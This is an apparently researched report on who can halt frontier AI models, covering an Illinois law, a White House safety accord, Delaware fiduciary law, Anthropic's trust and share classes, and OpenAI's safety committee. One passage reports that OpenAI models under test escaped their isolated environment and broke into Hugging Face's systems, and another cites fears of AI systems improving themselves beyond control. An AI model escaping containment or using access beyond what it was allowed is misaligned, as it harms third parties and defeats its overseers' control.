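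A provision in the same text comes closer to a legal stop. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The rule covers training as well as release, but it doesn't require the state to decide whether the model is safe.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the risks of frontier AI. According to Mondaq, the accord has four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team test whether those controls work, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to test them again. An independent committee of the company's board of directors is to oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the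 problems they find.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. It also does not define an independent auditor or require companies to publish audit results.

The accord is the broadest endorsement so far of a board committee for AI safety, and it calls for one at companies that have never been known for their ethics boards. But it doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. A committee could comply by reading the report, asking management for a plan and letting the launch go ahead. To halt the launch, it would need a power that the accord doesn't grant, most likely delegated by its own board under section 141.

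A company could give the accord's committee more weight by writing the committee into its safety framework, because California could then fine the company for bypassing it. Signatories that intend to heed the committee would give up very little by doing this, so whether they do it is a fair test of how seriously they took the accord.

### Could shareholders sue directors who halt a profitable product?

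People sometimes object that none of this power is usable, because directors who hold back a profitable model will end up in court. The worry has some basis. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are supposed to seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A shareholder could argue that directors who shelve a finished model out of concern for the public are giving away shareholders' money.

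Such a lawsuit would probably fail even at an ordinary company. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* calls the fear "largely overstated". Directors can usually plausibly argue that safety serves shareholders in the long run, since a model that causes a disaster is bad for business, and courts rarely second-guess them. Section 141 also allows directors to rely in good faith on reports from staff and from carefully chosen experts. A board that halts a release because its own safety team found a serious danger is therefore in a strong legal position.

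Weiss adds that startups can get investors to promise not to sue, and that people in Silicon Valley avoid suing founders because it would hurt their own reputations. This concern for reputation protects a company less when its shares are publicly traded, because a hedge fund that bought shares last week doesn't need an invitation to invest in the next startup. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so it can't rely on this reluctance to sue for much longer.

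PBC status gives directors firmer protection. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director meets the balancing duty if the decision is "informed and disinterested" and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who read the test results, asked what a delay would cost and then held back the model should easily meet this standard. A director with a large stake in a rival company might not, because the rival could profit from the halt. Owning shares in the company itself doesn't automatically count as a conflict.

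The first major court test came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have got the best price, as directors of an ordinary company can be required to do in a sale of control. The Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such obligation, because it would conflict with their duty to balance, and dismissed the claims under section 365.

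The case was about financing, and no court seems to have ruled on a PBC that halted a product. The shareholders had also conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent, which made the result easier to reach. But section 365 protects any decision that involves the balancing duty, and a decision to hold back a dangerous model for the public's sake clearly does. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest they have to balance, which is good advice for a safety committee too, even when it is deciding in a hurry on launch day.

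*Drakes Landing* also helps protect ethics boards against takeovers. A buyer who gained control of an AI company could dissolve its safety committee and release whatever the committee had held back. Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of Musk. Directors of a PBC have more freedom to turn down such a buyer.

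Section 367 also limits who can sue over the balancing duty. Shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less than 2%. At a private PBC worth $1 trillion, they would need $20 billion of shares. Once the company lists, they would need only $2 million, which many investment funds and some individuals could hold.

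Going public therefore makes lawsuits over a halt much easier to start, though not much easier to win. The same is true of lawsuits by shareholders who think the directors were reckless to release a model. They can sue once they own enough shares, but section 365 protects an informed and disinterested decision to release as much as one to halt.

Directors who halt a profitable model probably have more to fear from a shareholder vote than from a lawsuit. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, even at a public benefit corporation (PBC), unless a special share reserves that power for someone else.

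## How does Anthropic's trust work, and could it stop a model?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot order the company to hold back a model or stop a training run. It elects and removes directors, who have that power. But since Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust has been able to fill only three of the seven board seats without anyone else's agreement. If management disagreed, the trust could probably stop a model only with the help of at least one director it had not chosen alone.

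### The trustees and their purpose

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for an early investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In the meantime, the company asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design and turned the committee into a trust.

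Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), but shareholders who disagreed with a director for putting the public first could still replace that director. To address this, Anthropic created the trust, a shareholder that gains nothing when the share price rises.

The trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must see that Anthropic balances that benefit, and the interests of the people it affects, with shareholders' financial interests, so the purpose does not require them to put safety above everything else. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers for Anthropic who helped design the trust, reports that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. Trustees could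 cite the trust's purpose to support delaying a dangerous model, or to oppose the delay for fear that Anthropic would lose its lead.

The trust has places for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The main published check on a trustee is the short term, after which the other trustees can decline to reappoint them. Morley and his co-authors mention no power for Anthropic to dismiss a trustee.

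The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Shah now chairs the trust, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three newer trustees: Ben Bernanke, a former US Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined on October 21, 2026.

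Unlike Christiano, none of these four made their name in AI safety. The blogger thezvi read Anthropic's S-1 closely and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. (An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26.) Trustees don't need to be AI researchers to ask good questions, and an experimental physicist can presumably tell strong evidence from weak. But managers who want to release a model will usually know far more about it than the trustees, and trustees without technical confidence may find it hard to insist that the managers are wrong.

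### Who controls which votes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
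| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of "Class T directors" | No |

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's power over directors each come from a single share. Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, called Class F, so any four of the seven can decide general matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. General matters include the election of every director who isn't a Class T director. Two of the seven founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

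Published accounts seem to disagree about how many directors the trust elects. It elects four of the seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In the Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, the trust elects three and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

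The two counts are compatible because four of the seats belong to Class T directors, but the trust fully controls only three of them. Thezvi notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. According to the S-1, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors. The word "generally" is apparently there because of the seventh seat.

The nominating committee therefore matters a good deal. Companies listed on Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, ordinarily need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's formal power over its board makes it a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. This helps give her a say over the one director the trust needs for actual control of the board.

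A Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present. If all seven attend, a resolution needs four votes, but the trust can be sure of choosing only three directors.

| Decision | Can the trust win it alone? | Whose support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove three directors | Yes | Nobody's |
| Fill or empty the seventh seat | No | The nominating committee's |
| Elect the other three directors | No | Founder LLC's, which decides the vote |
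| Pass a board resolution to halt a model | No | At least one more director's |
| Dismiss the chief executive | No | At least one more director's |
| Win a general shareholder vote | No | The Class T share has no vote |

Even the three directors in the first row might not vote as the trustees hoped.

The trust had a stronger position before the listing. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published in 2024 by the newsletter ailabwatch, describes the corporate charter then in force, which the newsletter had obtained from the state of Delaware. That charter entitled the trust to elect three of five directors from November 2024, while investors and the holders of common stock chose the other two. The trust could therefore have filled a majority of the board on its own. It can still fill three seats alone, but the board has grown from five to seven.

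An empty seventh seat would probably favour management. If the trust's three directors wanted to halt a release and the founders' three did not, the motion would fail on a tied vote, and management could go ahead unless company rules required the board to approve the release. A nominating committee that opposed a halt would therefore have a reason to keep rejecting nominees. But neither the trust nor the committee can apparently remove a sitting seventh director on its own, so that director may be freer than the other six to decide a dispute on the evidence.

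### If the trustees wanted to stop a launch

Suppose that Anthropic's managers plan to release a model in three weeks, and the trustees come to believe it is too dangerous.

The trustees would need to know about a model before they could try to stop it. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions, but published descriptions of this right concern changes to the company or its business. For example, under the charter that ailabwatch read, the trust was entitled to five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares with at least half of the votes. A new model might not trigger any notice.

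Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. These two exceptions would rarely cover a safety test report. The right is fairly strong, but the trustees might not ask about a test result that nobody had mentioned to them.

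The trustees might then seek a second opinion. According to *The Filing*, on the blog thesythesis.ai, the trust can request external review of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. That would give it a modest role under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trustees could use a critical review as evidence when they raise concerns with the directors, but nothing published suggests that requesting one delays a release.

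Next, the trustees could tell management to wait. Advising the board and management is part of the trust's job, according to Anthropic's announcement that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been appointed a trustee. If management refused, the trustees could take their case to the directors. The three directors chosen by the trust alone would probably listen, but they would still have to persuade a fourth.

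The trustees could replace their own directors if those directors weren't convinced, but three weeks is little time to find three qualified people willing to join a public fight with one of the world's most valuable companies. The new directors would still have only three of the seven votes.

With a fourth vote, the board could order the chief executive to hold back the model and dismiss him if he refused. The trust could not do either itself. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had appointed most of the board. The 2026 prospectus doesn't give it that power either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to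 the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority."

The trust's best chance of stopping a model might be a split among the founders. Four founders who agreed with the trustees could direct the Class F share, and so choose the three directors the trust can't. Together, the trust and those four founders would control at least six of the seven seats, enough to overrule or replace Dario Amodei. The founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so a split doesn't look likely. But a serious dispute over whether a model was too dangerous to release is one of the few things that might divide them.

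Anthropic wants the trust to stay out of disputes over ordinary launches. It expects the board to make the important decisions, including whether to deploy a particular system, and the trust to concentrate on long-range questions. For example, the trust might ensure that the company's leaders have incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. The trust is better suited to this work because it can choose directors who will ask for those tests long before anyone sets a launch date.

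### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which might be able to act much faster. KSL names two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust appointed to the board, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he has plenty of experience with products that can't be sold until someone has checked the evidence.

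KSL's account doesn't mention any power to halt a model. If the committee only reviews risks and reports back, a launch can continue while the full board considers the report. If the board has delegated authority over releases, Narasimhan and Liddell could stop a release themselves, but the full board could normally reverse their decision, and the trust's three directors would not have enough votes to prevent the reversal.

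The committee might also be a natural choice to oversee auditors' reports under the White House accord that Anthropic signed in September. Anthropic could make the committee much more useful by publishing exactly what the committee can stop and whether management must wait for its answer.

### How others can change or remove the trust

Anthropic regards the trust as an experiment and allowed for changes to it. Morley and his co-authors describe three ways to make them. The trustees and shareholders can agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe".

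For a year, critics could not tell how large that majority had to be, until ailabwatch obtained the charter in 2024. Excluding the trust's own share, holders of 75% of the votes could approve a change to the trust's rights in the charter until November 2025, and 85% was required after that. A change could also pass with a smaller total. From November 2025, that alternative required the support of 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from the first investment round and 75% of the other investors' voting stock.

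Besides meeting these thresholds, an amendment needed approval from at least 75% of the directors, which means four people on a board of five. Once the trust had filled its three seats, its directors could have blocked any such change. Ailabwatch thought this would protect the trust well from changes to the charter, but not necessarily from changes to the separate trust agreement, which wasn't public. It also found a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the trust as long as the Class T share existed, and couldn't reconcile this with the amendment rules.

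It is unclear how much of this survived the listing. Investors' preferred shares normally turn into common stock when a company goes public, which would leave few preferred shares for the alternative route to count. Thezvi reads the S-1 as now letting the founders and employees overrule the trust together. If so, this may be one of the special matters on which Class E shares vote. Employees get those shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who could help the founders overrule the trust have at least given up some of the profit from doing so.

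If the 85% threshold still applied at the listed company and the founders' share counted towards it, public shareholders could never reach it alone, because they have at most 49.9% of the general vote. The founders couldn't reach it alone either, but they would need only about 70% of the remaining votes. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that favoured Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Since the listing, the threat to the trust has shifted from outside investors towards the founders, who are also the people it is most likely to need to restrain.

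The trust agreement lets Anthropic sue the trustees to enforce the trust, and gives the same right to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Ailabwatch worried that shareholders could use this right to undermine the trust. A later update to the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports advice that the arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules.

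That advice is probably right, since somebody has to be able to enforce a purpose trust. But most of the people who can sue the trustees would lose money from a halt. They have little reason to sue trustees who did nothing about a dangerous release, though they might sue trustees who went too far.

### The slow start

The trust has been slow to use its power. It was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but the election of Jay Kreps was not announced until May 2024. By then two of the original five trustees, Matheny and Christiano, had left. The LessWrong discussion of the charter includes complaints that the trust had replaced neither of them and had left another board seat empty.

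The trust became entitled to elect a majority of the board in November 2024. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined. The trust therefore took about 17 months to fully use its most important right. Kingston gives only a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust now elects a majority.

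There may be good reasons for the delay. Few people are both qualified to direct a company like Anthropic and free of conflicts of interest, and trustees who were happy with how the company was run may have preferred a careful search to a quick one. But if the trustees had wanted to halt a model in 2025, they would first have had to recruit directors they could have chosen months earlier. A trust that keeps its seats full and has a few possible replacements in mind could respond much faster without any change to its legal powers.

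### Is indirect power enough?

The best argument for Anthropic's design is that the trust is very hard to buy. The trustees own no stock, and they can't sell the Class T share. An investor who bought every Class A share still couldn't elect a Class T director. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each had stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal, but neither can vote on who fills the trust's board seats. A company that wanted Anthropic to release models faster would have to persuade the trustees or the founders.

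Indirect power may also prevent sudden crises. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from investors and staff. Worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors who also have duties to shareholders, so a few outsiders are less likely to suddenly dismiss its chief executive.

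Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. But she thought something like the OpenAI crisis could happen at Anthropic. If the trust's directors won over a fourth colleague, the board could dismiss Dario Amodei as abruptly as any other board could. The founders' new voting power makes such a dismissal less likely, but it also makes it harder for the trust to stop a model.

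Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anyone who bought shares after reading this could hardly claim that a costly halt came as a surprise. Thezvi nonetheless thinks that the S-1 plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety, so investors could read the warning and still see little reason to expect such a halt.

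The main argument against relying on the trust is that it may act too slowly, because a dangerous release may need an answer within days. The trust will probably have more influence once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic at that point. The other directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so hostile shareholders could not replace them all at once. But thezvi expects the founders to stay in control until well after the most dangerous period that Anthropic foresees, so the trust may become strong too late to help with the models it was created to guard against.

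The trust has been harder to assess because Anthropic described it publicly in 2023 without publishing the full agreement, which ailabwatch still couldn't see in 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes learning when the trust would gain its board seats as reassuring, but still raises concerns about investors' power over it. Gadinis expects the listing to make Anthropic more open, because many more people will be asking it questions.

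Openness would help the trust as well as its critics. Directors are more likely to take a private request from the trustees seriously if they know what the trustees can do if refused and believe they might do it. So far there seems to be no public record of the trust removing a director or threatening to.

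## What can the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit halt?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can itself stop a model's release, which Anthropic's trust cannot do. The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release. Its power to halt training or internal use is much less certain, partly because OpenAI hasn't published the two documents most likely to settle the question.

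### From advice to a veto

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had no power to stop anything when it began in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board of directors, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it. Five senior employees also belonged to it, including the chief scientist and the head of security. These employees were therefore helping to judge their own work, and the committee's advice went to a board that included Altman.

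Altman left the committee in September 2024, at the end of the review. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new committee as an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) noted that the committee had gone from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches.

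The announcement left some doubt about whether the SSC could delay a launch alone. The committee was to oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman. It would learn about test results from briefings by the company's leaders, although it would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay a release as the SSC's, without mentioning the full board.

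The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) nearly lost this authority. Under the restructuring that OpenAI proposed in December 2024, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education, with only a minority shareholder's powers over the for-profit company, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to the nonprofit losing control, and in October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead on conditions that preserved the SSC. Before then, OpenAI's board could probably have weakened the committee without asking anyone.

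### What the 2025 agreements require

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the most detail. The SSC can demand "mitigation measures" to make a model safer, and can even stop its release when the model is within the risk limits OpenAI has set for itself. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same power among its own conditions.

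The last part is useful because a safety framework covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor at biology or hacking, but testers find that it encourages delusions in people who are already unwell. The SSC could still stop the model even if it were below every capability threshold in the framework.

The California agreement also provides for the SSC to have an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. This right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments. The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period for this, while it requires at least 21 days' notice of a change of control.

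The agreements also restrict what directors may consider. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors would usually balance several interests. On safety and security, however, its charter requires them to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A shareholder who sued over a costly safety halt would in effect be suing the directors for following the charter.

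The rule is less effective at making directors halt something, because people can disagree in good faith about what benefits humanity. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A director who believes this could vote to release a risky model for the sake of the mission, without considering revenue.

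As the SSC's chair, Kolter cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This access is useful, but it depends on what managers tell the directors. If an engineer finds a problem and nobody reports it to the board, Kolter is no more likely than the directors to hear about it.

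OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation free access to the models, research and employees it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could presumably use this access to check a model for itself, by borrowing a few researchers to test it again.

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the right to remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation can replace directors "at any time". If OpenAI Group released a model that the SSC had halted, the Foundation could replace the directors with people who would dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create new shares that can vote on directors, so the company can't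 easily escape this control.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, as Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI Group's charter. They need a two-thirds vote and can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares at the restructuring, so removing a director against its wishes would have required the votes of about nine-tenths of the other shares. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Shareholders have no vote over the SSC, because its members serve on the nonprofit's board.

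Neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement alone, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. The agreement sets no fine for breaking it. The attorneys general can also use their ordinary powers over charities, and Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. A commercial motive would be hard to prove if the members had looked at the evidence and could explain how the release served the mission.

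### Who decides before a release

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI staff, assesses whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It sends recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides what to do. The SSC oversees that decision and can require a different one.

| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
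| Safety Advisory Group | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and whether to recommend its safeguards as sufficient | Company leadership |
| Company leadership, under Altman | Whether to accept the recommendation and release the model | The SSC |
| SSC | Whether to require more safeguards or halt the release | Possibly the Foundation's board, within the limits of the 2025 agreements |
| Foundation's board | Who sits on the SSC and on OpenAI Group's board | A court, if an attorney general sues successfully |

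The SSC can stop a release that Altman wants, whether or not the Safety Advisory Group supports it. But nothing in the agreements lets the SSC order a release that Altman has decided against, so it can only make OpenAI more cautious than its management would be.

The Foundation's board can't abolish the SSC or take away its power to halt releases without breaking the agreement with California. But the agreement protects the committee's authority more than its members. It named Kolter as the first chair without guaranteeing that he would keep the job, and its only lasting condition on membership is that the chair must not sit on OpenAI Group's board. A Foundation board that disliked a halt might be able to appoint members who would reverse it, perhaps without having to notify the attorney general.

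The Safety Advisory Group has less legal protection than the SSC. Its role comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the new framework doesn't give the group the same responsibility as the first. SB 53's penalties apply to the new framework, so this omission makes OpenAI less likely to be fined for ignoring the group.

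Not For Private Gain also found that the Preparedness Framework was out of date. OpenAI had last changed it in April 2025, before the restructuring. In September 2026 the framework still didn't reflect that OpenAI now consists of two organisations and that the SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board. It also didn't mention the SSC's power, under the agreement with California, to halt a model that the thresholds would allow.

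### Does the power reach training and internal use?

The agreements explicitly mention only halting releases, but there is a reasonable argument that the SSC's authority goes further. It oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment", and development presumably includes training. Its approval right covers OpenAI Group's actions in the same area. On this reading, the SSC could refuse to approve a training run it thought was unsafe.

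The argument against the SSC having power over training runs is that its approval right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", the restructuring of October 2025. OpenAI's public descriptions of that practice mostly concern launches. Managers could say that the SSC had never approved training runs before the restructuring, so the agreement didn't give it the right to approve them now.

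In practice the SSC may be able to pause training without claiming a right to do so, because the agreement doesn't limit "mitigation measures" to models that are ready for release. If the SSC required OpenAI to monitor every AI agent that can reach the internet, and OpenAI needed six weeks to build the monitor, training that uses those agents would have to stop for six weeks. Management might dispute the requirement, but it would find arguing against a safeguard more awkward than arguing against a pause.

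This uncertainty mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. A veto over releases couldn't have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them was not required. OpenAI fixed a server that the models had crashed, then resumed cyber tests on July 7.

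Not For Private Gain argues that the agreements were meant to cover exactly this kind of decision. That seems right for the mission-only rule, since it is hard to think of a clearer security issue than whether to keep testing models that are escaping. But this doesn't necessarily mean the SSC had to approve each test, and there is no public evidence on whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack.

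California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over how it developed and tested its models. According to the L.A. Times, the state alleges a public nuisance and a violation of its law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The newspaper doesn't mention a breach of the 2025 agreement. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, should have a copy of the contract that defines the SSC's approval right, so he can judge much better than outsiders whether OpenAI broke it.

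A power to block releases might not prevent a danger that particularly worries one of the SSC's members. Paul Christiano, who was among the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He is particularly worried that companies will automate AI research and that AI systems will then improve themselves very quickly, which could happen inside a company before it releases anything. He includes slowing development among the steps that developers can take, but if the SSC can only block releases, it cannot directly order a slowdown.

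The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. It is unclear whether the safety committee played any part in the pause.

OpenAI has made one other promise that clearly covers development. Its Charter, a statement of principles, commits it to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter's principles. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment isn't in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to legally bind the company. There is also no public explanation of who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

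### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". The closest thing to a definition is in its agreement with California, which applies the mission-only rule to safety and security issues, "including in connection with all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members. This is somewhat circular, because the SSC is supposed to act only on safety and security issues, yet an issue seems to qualify if the SSC acts on it.

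The circularity might help an assertive committee. For example, Not For Private Gain raises the question of whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the SSC decided that the contract raised a security issue, OpenAI Group's directors would have to set profit aside when dealing with it. But managers could reply that the contract was an ordinary sale and outside the SSC's authority. Lobbying is further from the SSC's core work, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering it.

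Two unpublished documents could probably settle most of these disputes. One is a written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's directors unanimously set out the SSC's authority. California's agreement quotes only one passage from it. The full text should show whether the SSC can act without the rest of the board, which OpenAI's announcement of September 16 left in doubt.

The other is the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. It should show what managers have to submit for approval and how early. It may also show what happens if the SSC doesn't reply in time. If silence counts as approval, the committee's five members could lose their veto over a model by overlooking a request. A third document, on the staff and resources that OpenAI Group provides to the Foundation, is also private.

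OpenAI has no obvious good reason to keep the first two secret. A description of a committee's authority shouldn't reveal how a model works or help a competitor build one. The attorney general can already read the contract, and the public can't sue to enforce it, so the worry that exact wording would invite lawsuits seems weak too.

### Two boards with nine directors in common

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement partly "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 the Foundation announced two more directors for both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Both companies are OpenAI customers.

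The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano took that seat on September 9. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

It is slightly unclear whether this meets California's terms. The agreement calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to that role. This seems to describe moving an existing director off OpenAI Group's board, but Christiano was new to both boards. Delaware requires only that two directors not serve on OpenAI Group's board, a condition Christiano clearly satisfies. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but calls it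 "the bare minimum".

Moving an existing director would have left eight of ten directors on both boards instead of nine of eleven, so the choice made almost no difference to the overlap. It probably mattered more to the SSC, which gained somebody who had led alignment research at OpenAI and evaluated frontier models for the US government.

The overlap causes less legal conflict on safety questions than it might seem to, because a director of both organisations must put the mission first at the Foundation and consider only the mission at OpenAI Group. But it is hard to check whether a director has disregarded the share price when deciding whether to delay a product. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors serving just before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company, for instance, runs the platform Poe, a large OpenAI customer.

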